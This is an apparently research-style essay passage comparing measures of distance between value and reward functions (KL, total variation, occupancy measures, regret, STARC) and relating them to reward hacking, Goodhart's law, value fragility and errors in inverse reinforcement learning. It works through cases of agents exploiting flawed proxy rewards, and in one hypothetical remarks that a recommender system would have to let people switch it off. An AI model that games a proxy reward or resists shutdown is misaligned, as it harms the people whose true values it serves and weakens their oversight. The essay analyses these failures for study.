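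A score of 0.67 seems high for a reward function that would have the car accept a one-in-ten chance of crashing rather than stay parked. A reward function whose only mistake was to prefer staying parked to driving safely would also score 0.67, although that mistake would make the car useless rather than dangerous.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether TAC helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners worked with Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid in which an agent must find food and water and can't eat while thirsty. They saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and then chose between two reward functions in each of four rounds. They did this with only the reward functions, with TAC scores added, and with both TAC scores and a chart of how the rankings differed.

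| Information | Chose the better function | Workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| With TAC and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

With only the reward functions, six of the eleven participants did no better than guessing, which would get half the choices right, while three made no mistakes. Participants also worked faster with TAC on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the measured times didn't include producing the ranking.

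The researchers generated that ranking from the task's own measure of success, the number of time steps without hunger, but told participants that it came from a domain expert. The same measure then determined which reward function was better. Participants could probably have done well by always picking the higher TAC. The study is good evidence that engineers find reward functions hard to read and that agreement on 12 trajectories can predict which function trains a better agent in a small grid. It provides much less evidence about whether TAC works with rankings from real people, which may be inconsistent.

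To get a varied sample, the researchers took the 12 trajectories from agents they had partly trained on different reward functions. The resulting scores correlated highly with scores from 1,200 trajectories. A less varied sample could miss a serious fault, much as EPIC failed to detect Mirage's fault when coverage was narrow.

In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people had the harder job of tuning a reward function themselves. With TAC, they reported a 30% lower workload, and agents trained on their final reward functions succeeded more often, but they still went through about 40 versions. The paper also uses TAC as an objective for learning a reward function automatically.

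### Strength of preference

Suppose a machine ranks the four outcomes as P does but gives them utilities of 10, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The rankings are identical, so every distance in this section between them is zero. Yet the machine would give up b for a gamble with a 3% chance of a and a 97% chance of d, because it assigns the gamble an expected utility of 0.3 and b only 0.2. By P's utilities, this trade lowers the expected utility from 9 to 0.3, a loss of 87% of the gap between the best and worst outcomes.

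Ranking gambles as well as outcomes recovers some of the missing information. In the driving example, suppose a safe drive has a utility of 10 and staying parked has a utility of 0. A person who would rather stay parked than take the 10% risk of a crash must then give the crash a utility below −90. Each further gamble narrows the range, as with Ana's concert and tax return. But every comparison takes time, and the number of possible gambles is unlimited.

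Ignoring strength of preference is an advantage when there is no way to compare strengths between people. If P and Q had both given d a 7 instead of a 0, their rankings would not change, but the Pearson distance between them would rise from 0.18 to 0.63. If the numbers come from choices between gambles, that rise reflects a real change in what the two would choose. If they are answers on a ten-point questionnaire, the rise may show only that P and Q avoid low marks. The Kendall distance stays at 0.5 however they use the scale, as long as neither person's ranking changes.

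It avoids the comparison by counting every preference equally. P's slight preference for a over b counts as much as P's strong aversion to d. Someone with one deep conviction and dozens of mild tastes will therefore seem closer to people who share the tastes than to people who share only the conviction.

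## Differences between the policies that values lead to

We can also compare two sets of values by the choices they lead to. Unlike a ranking, a policy can reflect strength of preference, because an agent that sometimes chooses badly tends to make minor mistakes more often than serious ones.

Suppose that P, Q and R are Boltzmann-rational, so each chooses an outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. P's utilities for a, b, c and d are 10, 9, 8 and 0, Q's are 8, 9, 10 and 0, and R's are 10, 9, 8 and 11. Their choice probabilities are:

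| Outcome | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 66.5% | 9.0% | 23.7% |
| b | 24.5% | 24.5% | 8.7% |
| c | 9.0% | 66.5% | 3.2% |
| d | 0.003% | 0.003% | 64.4% |

### Comparing choice probabilities

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Total variation is symmetric and runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never make the same choice. P is 0.58 from Q and 0.64 from R. Total variation counts a rise in an action's probability from 0% to 1% the same as a rise from 50% to 51%, even though the first means an agent has started doing something it never did before.

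Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses the ratio of the probabilities instead:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

The KL divergence from P to Q averages the natural logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's, weighted by P's probabilities. The logarithm is 2 for a, 0 for b, −2 for c and 0 for d, so the divergence is 0.665 × 2 − 0.090 × 2 = 1.15. KL is not symmetric in general, although P and Q happen to give 1.15 in both directions. It is infinite if the first policy ever does something that the second never does.

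Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric alternative. It is the average of two KL divergences, one from each policy to an equal mixture of both. It never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, and its square root satisfies the triangle inequality. The divergence is 0.25 between P and Q and 0.30 between P and R.

### Why the direction matters

The KL from P to R is 1.03, so by this measure R is slightly closer to P than Q is. But the KL from R to P is 6.05, so in that direction R is much further from P than Q is.

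The divergence weights the logarithm of each probability ratio by the first policy's probability of choosing that outcome. When P comes first, the total is about 1.03, because P is 2.8 times as likely as R to choose each of a, b and c, and the logarithm of 2.8 is 1.03. The policies differ far more over d, but P chooses d only about once in 33,000 times, so d adds almost nothing. When R comes first, the total is about 6.05. R chooses d 64% of the time and is about 21,000 times as likely to do so as P, so d adds 6.42, and the other three outcomes subtract 0.37.

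KL also measures how quickly an observer could tell two agents apart. If P is choosing, each choice multiplies the odds that the agent is P rather than R by about 2.8 on average (a geometric mean). If R is choosing, each choice multiplies the odds that it is R by about 420, because a single choice of d is very strong evidence for R.

When judging a machine against a person, I think the machine's policy should usually be the first argument of the KL divergence. If a machine does what the person would do half the time and something monstrous that the person would never do the other half, the KL from the person to the machine is only log 2, or 0.69, while the KL from the machine to the person is infinite. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) puts the policy for the estimated values first for a similar reason, so that the measure penalises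 an estimate for favouring actions that are bad by the true values.

Even after we choose a direction for the KL divergence, its value depends on the units of utility, because a Boltzmann-rational agent's choices do. If we divide everyone's utilities by ten, the KL divergence from P is 0.01 to Q and 0.08 to R, so Q is now closer. Anyone reporting a divergence between Boltzmann policies therefore has to say how they fixed the units.

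Each state has its own divergence, so somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give more weight to states the agent has visited more often, because there is more evidence about its preferences there. This weighting is reasonable for judging an estimate, but it can hide a disagreement about a rare emergency.

### Where a policy leads

Small differences in the probabilities of actions can have large effects later. Suppose two robots work at the top of a staircase. One never steps over the edge, while the other has a 1% chance of stepping over it at each time step and can't climb back up. The total variation distance between their policies at the top is only 0.01, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the second robot spends about half of its discounted time at the bottom.

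Occupancy measures capture this difference. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define the occupancy of a state s and action a as:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in s and taking a at time t)

The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies add up to 1, so total variation, KL and the other divergences apply to them too. The robots' occupancy measures are 0.50 apart in total variation. If two policies' occupancy measures are t apart in total variation, then for any reward function their average discounted rewards differ by at most t times the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. A small difference in action probabilities doesn't give a comparable guarantee unless the process is short.

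Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on flawed reward functions, with a penalty for moving too far from an ordinary base policy. In a simulation of diabetes care, the flawed reward put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. A policy could give only slightly less insulin than the base policy and still push glucose far outside the healthy range. These are the true rewards, in thousands, with the best penalty of each type:

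| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Flawed reward, penalty on action probabilities | −73.4 |
| Flawed reward, penalty on occupancy | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

The advantage was much smaller in a traffic simulation, where the corresponding penalties gave −1.29 and −1.15. The two comparisons are the same in a one-off choice, so the figures for P, Q and R apply to both.

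Occupancy is harder to measure because one has to follow each policy through its environment. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train an extra network to estimate the divergence. They also found that chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of the occupancies and subtracts 1, often worked better than KL. It is more sensitive to things the second policy hardly ever does, so it is about 13,700 from R to P and 1.8 from P to R.

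How far a policy has moved from good behaviour doesn't show whether the change is an improvement. In four small gridworlds, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares a safe policy, a policy trained on the true reward and a policy that exploits a flawed reward. It tests whether any penalty on occupancy distance from the safe policy would rank the policy trained on the true reward first. In many cases none did. No penalty can rank that policy above the exploitative one if it earns less of the flawed reward and is at least as far from the safe policy.

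### The cost of letting somebody else choose

Best-response distance is one valuer's regret when another chooses. For a single choice between outcomes, it is:

D = U(best outcome by U) − U(best outcome by V)

U is the utility function of the valuer who bears the loss, and V is the chooser's. Q would choose c, so P would lose 2, while R would choose d, so P would lose 10. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add up such losses over a series of estimates.

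Dividing P's regret by 10, the gap between P's best and worst outcomes, gives a normalised regret of 0.2 if Q chooses and 1.0 if R chooses. This calculation uses only the policy that is best for the chooser, whereas STARC's bounds on regret cover every pair of policies.

Here too, the loss depends on who chooses for whom. If P chooses for R, R gets a, which R values at 10, instead of d, which R values at 11. R's worst outcome is worth 8, so R loses one-third of the gap between its best and worst outcomes. If R chooses for P, P gets its worst outcome and loses the whole gap. A symmetric figure, such as the average of 0.67, would describe neither loss. If the concern is what a machine might do to people, the loss should be measured by people's values.

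The table lists the measures with the figures for the four outcomes. The first five rows use Boltzmann policies, and the rest assume that each valuer picks the best outcome.

| Measure | Symmetric? | Policies to solve first | P and Q | P and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Yes | Both | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Jensen–Shannon | Yes | Both | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| KL from P | No | Both | 1.15 | 1.03 |
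| KL to P | No | Both | 1.15 | 6.05 |
| Total variation between occupancies | Yes | Both, and where they lead | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Best-response distance, by P's utilities | No | The best for each valuer | 2 | 10 |
| Normalised regret, by P's utilities | No | The best for each, and P's worst | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Normalised regret if P chooses, by the other's utilities | No | The best for each, and the other's worst | 0.2 | 0.33 |

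Solving a policy means computing it from the values, which is trivial for four outcomes but may take a long training run for a robot. The measures in the first five rows can be calculated without solving the policies if one can watch both agents and count their choices. Calculating regret always requires knowing the values of whoever bears the loss.

### From weak measures to strong ones

Abdel Sadek and colleagues order their measures by how much an estimate of somebody's values has to get right. Best-response distance is the weakest, because the estimate only has to identify the best action. KL between Boltzmann policies is stronger, because the estimate has to reproduce the probability of every action. The strongest measures compare the utilities themselves, for example by the largest gap for any one action. These measures fix the total of each set of utilities, because otherwise adding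 a constant to every utility in a set would change the distance. With equal totals, the largest gap is 2 between P and Q and 8.25 between P and R.

They prove that a small KL guarantees a small best-response distance. An inequality named after Mark Pinsker shows that total variation is at most √(KL/2), so no action's probability can differ by more than that amount, δ. The action that the estimate rates highest must therefore have a true probability close to the highest one, which means that its true utility is close to the best. With m actions and δ below 1/m, the loss is at most:

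(1/β) log((1 + mδ)/(1 − mδ))

Here β is the constant that multiplies utility in the exponential. For four actions and β = 1, a KL of 0.02 limits the loss to 0.85. Once the KL reaches 0.125, the bound no longer limits the loss, so it doesn't help with P, Q and R.

The reverse doesn't hold. An agent that always takes the same action might care only about that action, or it might be indifferent between all of them. Both explanations fit its behaviour, so we couldn't tell them apart even if we watched it forever. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this case to prove that if all we know about an agent is that its average regret shrinks towards zero, we can learn its favourite action but cannot be sure of learning the rest of its preferences.

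We can learn more from a Boltzmann-rational agent's choices because it makes mistakes. P chooses a about 2.7 times as often as b, so their utilities differ by the logarithm of 2.7, which is about 1. With enough choices, we could recover all of P's utilities this way, apart from an added constant. But P chooses d only about once in 33,000 times, so we would need a very long record to estimate how much P dislikes it. Behaviour is therefore least informative about the outcomes people most want to avoid, and the error bound in the paper likewise gets worse as the rarest action gets rarer.

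### Different values, one policy

Suppose Sam gives a, b, c and d utilities of 10, 0, 8 and 9. Sam and P both like a best, but they rank the other three outcomes in opposite orders. If each chooses their favourite, their policies are identical and each has zero regret when the other chooses. But the Pearson distance between their utilities, with equal weights on the outcomes, is 0.80.

The disagreement leads to regret when a, the shared favourite, is blocked, as in the example from Gleave and colleagues. P then chooses b and Sam chooses d, and each has a regret of 1.0 when the other chooses.

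Sam's values also show that normalised regret violates the triangle inequality. P's regret is 0 if Sam chooses, and Sam's is 0.1 if R chooses, but P's is 1.0 if R chooses, far more than the sum of the other two. So regret can be small between a person and a machine, and between that machine and its successor, but large between the person and the successor. Averaging the two directions doesn't fix this, since P and Sam are then 0 apart and Sam and R are 0.22 apart, but P and R are 0.67 apart.

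The difference between P and Sam appears when choice is randomised, because P then sometimes chooses b and Sam sometimes chooses d. The KL divergence between their Boltzmann policies is 2.20 in both directions, almost twice the divergence between P and Q. Total variation gives the opposite order, with a distance from P of 0.24 for Sam and 0.58 for Q.

### Nearly equal values, policies that never coincide

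Suppose two valuers agree that b is worth 9 and d is worth 0. The first values a at 10.001 and c at 10, and the second values a at 10 and c at 10.001. The Pearson distance between their utilities is less than 0.0001, yet the first always chooses a and the second always chooses c. The total variation distance between their policies is 1, the maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that this kind of jump can happen wherever there is a tie for the best action. If no reward changes by more than ε, no action's best achievable long-run value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), but the best action can still change abruptly. Changing the rewards by at most (1 + γ)ε is enough to raise the long-run value of one tied action by ε, which makes it the only best action, however small ε is. If the agent had been choosing evenly among m tied actions, its policy in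 that state moves by (m − 1)/m in total variation, which is at least half the maximum.

Xu applies this to language models. If a reward depends only on correctness, a correct answer in free text earns the same reward as that answer in a structured format. A tiny bonus for formatting makes the structured answer strictly better, so the best policy switches to it completely.

A jump in policy can reflect a real disagreement. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives an example in which the reward is cx, so the agent should go right if c is positive and left if it is negative. Two small values of c on either side of zero give almost the same rewards, but like εR and −εR they express opposite preferences, so the jump is justified. By contrast, the two valuers who nearly tie options a and c agree about almost everything else, and if one chooses for the other, the regret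 is only 0.0001. For near-ties, regret is a better guide than the difference in behaviour.

Another remedy is to make both agents choose at random. Suppose each agent maximises its reward plus α times its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. The result is a Boltzmann policy, where α is the temperature, equal to 1/β. Xu proves that in every state:

TV ≤ (largest difference in reward)/(2α(1 − γ))

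For the two valuers who nearly tie a and c, with a temperature of 1 and a single choice, the bound is 0.0005 and the actual total variation is 0.0004. Smoothing makes the agent sometimes take worse actions, which at this temperature lowers P's average utility from 10 to 9.57. Lowering the temperature makes worse actions rarer but weakens the bound. At 0.0001, the two valuers would again almost never make the same choice.

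### Skill and beliefs

Two agents with the same values can still behave differently if one is less skilled. Suppose an agent has exactly P's utilities but chooses less reliably, at a temperature of 10 instead of 1. It picks d 12% of the time, and the KL from it to P is 1.09. That is almost as large as the 1.15 from Q, whose values do differ from P's.

False beliefs can have an even larger effect. If a menu swaps the labels of a and d, someone with P's utilities who trusts the menu will choose d 67% of the time. The KL from this person to P is 6.65, more than the 6.05 from R, who wants d. An observer who saw only the choices would conclude that the misinformed person's values were further from P's than R's were.

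Beliefs also change as people learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone who tries many film genres before discovering that they like thrillers. A recommendation system that treats every choice as a considered preference would get this person's tastes wrong early on.

To infer values from behaviour, researchers therefore need a model of how the two are related. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, examine the usual models, in which people choose optimally, are Boltzmann-rational or maximise reward plus an entropy term. They find that even a slightly wrong model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

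It would help to learn the model of a person's decision process from the same behaviour as their values. But Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that looking for the simplest combination of values and decision process that fits a single set of data can't identify both. Separating them takes other evidence, such as what the person knew when they chose, or how they choose when the task is easy.

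## When a small distance still allows a large loss

The regret bounds for EPIC and STARC imply that a machine whose values are close enough to a person's can't do them much harm. Many people who worry about advanced AI believe nearly the opposite. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it reproduce human morality reliably and in detail. He has compared getting a goal system 90% right to dialling nine of the ten digits in a phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% like the person you wanted. Aliens who shared nearly all human values but were much harder to bore might spend most of their resources replaying one superb experience with slight changes to the pixels.

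Carlsmith restates the thesis for any two agents, including two humans. If their values still differ slightly after both have reflected, a future that one of them optimises very intensely will, by default, be worth little to the other. He doesn't think this is always true. For example, somebody who wants at least one paperclip to exist loses nothing when another agent makes as many as possible.

Carlsmith also asks whether the optimisation has to be extreme. Even a half-hearted paperclip maker produces little that people value, but its values are far more than slightly different from ours. A system that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, with a slightly mistaken idea of each, might behave well until it searched hard enough to find cases where its ideas and ours differ. Carlsmith suspects that the argument needs the optimisation to be somewhat extreme, but leaves open how extreme.

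If two utility functions differ by at most ε for every outcome, an agent that picks the best outcome by one function loses at most 2ε by the other, for the same reason as in EPIC's regret bound. More optimisation doesn't raise this limit. A large loss therefore requires the functions to disagree greatly about some outcome, and the distance between them can stay small only if it gives that outcome little weight.

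### Features left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose goal includes only some of the attributes of the world that people value. In the model, people always want more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal must be at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further to raise one that its goal includes.

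Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement can at first raise the total to 20, the highest possible, when all four are at 5. If it continues, revenue and engagement end at 7.1 and the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1.

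That failure is mild for a goal that omits half of what the designers care about, because pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers worse cases, where utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the goal includes. The theorem requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and that an omitted attribute can fall low enough for this to happen.

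Omitting a single attribute from the goal can cause a large loss. Suppose there are 100 attributes, raising one to level s takes eˢ units of effort, and 100 units are available. Utility is again the sum, so the best achievable world has every attribute at 0. If a robot's goal omits one attribute, the robot can let that attribute fall as far as it will go and use the freed effort to raise each of the others by about 0.01, a total gain of about 1. If the omitted attribute can fall to −1,000, utility drops by about 999.

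Yet in a sample of ordinary worlds, where all 100 attributes vary independently and by similar amounts, the robot's goal has a correlation of 0.995 with the true utility, which gives a Pearson distance of only 0.05. The omitted attribute is nowhere near −1,000 in any of the sampled worlds.

### Proxies that can't backfire

A proxy is a reward function that stands in for the true one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when optimising a proxy can never lower the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward function hackable if the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

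In one example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because whenever it gives one set of clean rooms a higher reward than another, the first set is worth at least as much to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the two other rooms, which are worth more to the owner.

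Even the safe proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on the proxy. Always cleaning just the kitchen scores 0, but the owner values it at 1 and the attic policy at 0.5. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that this problem is general in environments with finitely many states and actions. When every randomised policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives all policies the same value. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

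This result is weaker support for fragility than it seems, because the definition of hackability ignores the size of the loss. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if the owner could never lose more than a thousandth of the value of a clean room. Skalse, Howe and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It also counts policies that score low on the proxy and high on the true reward, which a learning agent is unlikely to find. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. In STARC terms, their theorem means that almost any distance above zero allows some loss, but we still need the distance to estimate how much.

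### Goodhart's law as an angle

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study it in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* by measuring the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward, using only the parts of each that affect how it orders policies. This angle is a STARC metric.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tested proxy rewards in grids, trees and random environments. Each proxy was a blend of a random true reward and a second random reward. As the proxy was optimised with increasing pressure, the true reward rose at first and later fell in 19.3% of cases. This percentage is less useful than the paper's explanation of the drop. It counts drops of any size and depends on how the rewards were generated, so it is weak evidence of how often real systems would fail.

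We can picture each policy's occupancy measure as a point in a room, where the point's height is its proxy reward. Training starts somewhere in the middle and climbs straight up. During this climb, the true reward also rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. When training reaches the sloping ceiling, it follows the slope towards the highest corner.

Suppose the ceiling rises by 1 for every 10 across, and the true reward points 30° from vertical, leaning away from that corner. Moving 10 across and 1 up then raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 4.1. If the angle were only 5°, the same move would raise the true reward by 0.1. The true reward falls when the angle is greater than 5.7°, which is the slope of the ceiling. A flatter ceiling would lower this threshold.

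Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop training. If the angle is at most θ, training can safely continue while each unit of movement raises the proxy by at least sin θ times the proxy's size. In their experiments, this rule prevented every drop in the true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it must prevent a drop for every possible true reward within the angle, including many that further training would have improved. The rule also requires an upper limit on the angle, and if that estimate is too low, the true reward may fall as far as it would with no rule.

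### Agreement on ordinary behaviour

Designers usually judge a proxy by imagining or sampling ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy as a reward function that correlates positively with the true reward over the steps that some base policy takes. They call it hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because, when people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes.

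The four-outcome example shows how little such a correlation can guarantee. If the base policy is P's Boltzmann policy, it chooses d only 0.003% of the time. When we weight the outcomes by how often this policy chooses them, the correlation between P's and R's utilities is 0.996, so their Pearson distance is 0.05, compared with 0.91 when the outcomes have equal weight. Yet an agent that maximises R's utilities always chooses d, which is worth 0 to P, while the base policy gives P an average of 9.57. The same weighting puts Q almost 1 away from P, although Q hates d as much as P does.

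Reward functions learned from data have the same weakness. Skalse and colleagues point out that testing a learned reward only establishes its accuracy on data like the test set, and optimising the reward moves the agent away from such data. The average error can be 0.001 even when the error is 10 on an outcome that makes up one in 10,000 examples, and Mirage exploited a gap of this kind.

A low enough average error limits the loss if every outcome appears in the data. If the rarest outcome makes up a share w of the examples and the average error is e, no single error can exceed e/w, so the loss can't exceed 2e/w. But when the data are P's choices, keeping P's loss below 1 would require an average error below 0.000015.

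One remedy is Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for moving away from the base policy. They prove that the proxy minus a suitable penalty gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. We can see why by splitting the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. If r is the correlation and χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the new policy to the base policy, then:

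gain in true reward ≥ r × (gain in proxy) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)

Both gains are in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. The last term is the largest possible fall in the remainder. For an agent that always chooses d, χ² is about 33,000. Even with a correlation of 0.996, the formula allows P to lose 14.7 standard deviations, or 9.57 units of utility, which is exactly what P loses.

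Another remedy is to correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward isn't hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, so optimising it yields at least as much true reward as the reference policy does. This holds even if the repaired reward is wrong in some places, but the result may still be far from the best possible one.

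### Why the regret bounds still hold

These failures are consistent with the theorem that a small STARC distance rules out a large loss, because STARC distance covers every step that could affect an agent's choices and the constant in the theorem's bound can be very large.

For a single choice between outcomes, we can calculate a suitable constant. Let D be the Pearson distance between two valuers' utilities, and let w₁ and w₂ be the two smallest weights that any outcomes have in the comparison. If one valuer switches between any two gambles because the other likes the second at least as much, then:

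loss ≤ √(1/w₁ + 1/w₂) × D

The loss here is a share of the gap between the first valuer's best and worst outcomes. Between P and Q, with equal weights, the formula limits the loss to 50%, and the gamble discussed earlier cost P 36%. The constant grows quickly when some outcomes have little weight or there are many outcomes:

| Outcomes and weights | Constant | Distance that rules out a loss above 10% |
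|---|---|---|
| Four outcomes, equal weights | 2.8 | 0.035 |
| Four outcomes, weighted by P's choices | 182 | 0.0005 |
| A million outcomes, equal weights | 1,414 | 0.00007 |

So a distance of 0.05 between P and R, weighted by P's choices, doesn't rule out anything.

The last row of the table shows that even coverage isn't enough when there are many outcomes. Suppose there are a million outcomes, and one valuer rates half of them 1 and the other half 0. A second valuer gives the same ratings, except for a 2 on one of the outcomes the first rates 0. The two valuers are only 0.002 apart, but if the second chooses, the first gets nothing. This is similar to Yudkowsky's example of a phone number with one wrong digit, and it is consistent with the theorem.

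Omitting a feature can make the problem worse. If an attribute never varies in the sample, outcomes where it falls sharply get zero weight, and no constant multiple of the distance can bound the loss. If the description of outcomes leaves the attribute out, two worlds that differ only in that attribute count as the same outcome, so no distance calculated from that description can reflect a disagreement about them.

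### How much optimisation it takes

The four-outcome example also gives one answer to Carlsmith's question about extremity. Suppose an agent draws options at random from P's ordinary behaviour and picks the best one by R's utilities. The agent optimises harder when it draws more options.

| Options drawn | Chance of choosing d | P's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 9.57 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 9.997 |
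| 1,000 | 3% | 9.70 |
| 10,000 | 26% | 7.39 |
| 100,000 | 95% | 0.49 |

Mild optimisation of R's utilities is good for P, because it replaces b and c with a. The loss becomes serious only once the agent has searched widely enough to find d. How much optimisation counts as extreme therefore depends on how rare the disputed outcomes are, and a computer can easily search through 100,000 options.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, discuss the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They separate it from the question of how much optimisation it takes to cause such harm, and how this depends on the goal. They take no position on whether the extinction claim is true, and they doubt that existing models can settle it. An informative model would need, among other things, to let the agent dismantle almost any part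 of its environment and to include outcomes that represent extinction. Small grids and four-attribute recommendation systems fall well short of these requirements, so the theorems about them show how a large loss could happen but not how likely it is.

People can also limit the optimisation themselves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete goal can be harmless if the robot leaves unmentioned attributes unchanged, and that people can keep gaining by regularly updating the goal to cover whichever attributes bring the most utility per unit of resources. Updating works only if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. In the recommendation example, somebody who switched the system off when all four attributes reached 5 would get the best possible result from a goal that mentions only two of them. However, they would have to notice that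 moment even though well-being is hard to measure, and the system would have to let them switch it off.

Values can also overlap enough to prevent a large loss. *On the fragility of values* considers a machine that maximises the sum of human utility and some unrelated goal. The post argues that this machine would still create a good world, so values are fairly robust once fully specified and fragile only while somebody is trying to define them. One reply adds that people can end up with plenty of something nobody is maximising, as they have with carbon dioxide.

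How well this works depends on how few resources the machine needs to satisfy people. Suppose it has 1,000 units of resources to divide, W is the number it keeps, and h units spent on people give them a utility U of 100h/(h + 1). The machine then maximises U + W by spending 9 units on people, who get 90% of the utility that all 1,000 units would have given them. If we compare U with U + W over all possible divisions, weighted equally, the Pearson distance is 0.80, which is more than the 0.71 between unrelated utilities. So the loss can be small even when the distance is large, if the machine chooses the division.

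The result is much worse if human utility doesn't level off. If each unit spent on people adds 0.9 to U, and each unit the machine keeps adds 1 to W, the machine keeps everything. It also keeps everything under the original formula if W counts 100 times as much.

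## Obtaining the value functions to be compared

P, Q and R have their utilities listed in a table, but people and language models don't. To measure the distance between any two of these, we first have to infer their value functions, and the errors in those functions affect the measured distance.

### Watching what somebody does

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. The observer records how often an agent takes each action in each state and assumes a behavioural model, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer then looks for a reward function that would produce the recorded policy.

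Suppose Ana is Boltzmann-rational with a constant of 1 and washes up on 73% of evenings. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so washing up must be worth about 1 more to her in the long run than leaving the dishes. Rewards of 1 for washing up and 0 for leaving the dishes would fit, and so would her actual rewards of −2 and −3. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that even unlimited data of this kind can't distinguish between reward functions that differ only by potential shaping or S'-redistribution.

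An agent that never makes mistakes reveals less about its rewards. If Ana always washes up and her kitchen starts out tidy, nobody ever sees what she does in a messy one. Her rewards in a messy kitchen could be almost anything, as long as they don't make leaving the dishes the better choice.

### Asking which of two is better

Another source is a person's judgements about pairs of histories. The usual model treats each judgement as a Boltzmann-rational choice. If G₁ and G₂ are the returns, then:

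P(second preferred) = exp(βG₂)/(exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

With β = 1, Ana would prefer a single evening of washing up to an empty history, which has a return of 0, about 12% of the time. The log-odds of that preference are −2, which is her reward for washing up. Unlimited comparisons between short stretches of behaviour therefore determine the reward for every possible step, whereas comparisons between complete histories leave some potential shaping undetermined.

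Someone who never made a mistake when comparing histories would reveal only how they rank them. When outcomes depend on chance, this ranking may not be enough even to find the best policy, because a policy can then lead to several different histories, and the best choice can depend on how strongly the person prefers one history to another. The frequency of mistakes provides information about strength of preference, but only if it follows the assumed formula.

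Combining two sources of information about a person's values leaves less undetermined than using either alone if the sources have different gaps. However, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues find that most sources have similar gaps in any one environment, so observing the same person in several environments may help more.

### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

Real people are not Boltzmann-rational. Psychologists have found, for example, that a hyperbolic curve fits how people discount the future better than a constant discount factor γ does. Skalse and Abate study how much it matters when a behavioural model is wrong in such ways. They call a model ε-robust if, among other conditions, fitting it to the agent's behaviour always gives a reward function within ε of the true one, as measured by a STARC distance scaled to run from 0 to 1.

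One of their theorems is about the discount factor. Let f_γ be any behavioural model that uses discount factor γ and gives the same policy for reward functions that differ only by potential shaping at γ. If γ₁ ≠ γ₂, then:

f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f_γ₂, for any ε < 0.5

γ₁ is the discount factor the observer assumes, and γ₂ is the agent's. The theorem holds however close these are and for any discount factor used in the distance. The only condition on the environment is that, in at least one state, the choice of action affects where the agent goes next. All the standard models satisfy the condition on f_γ.

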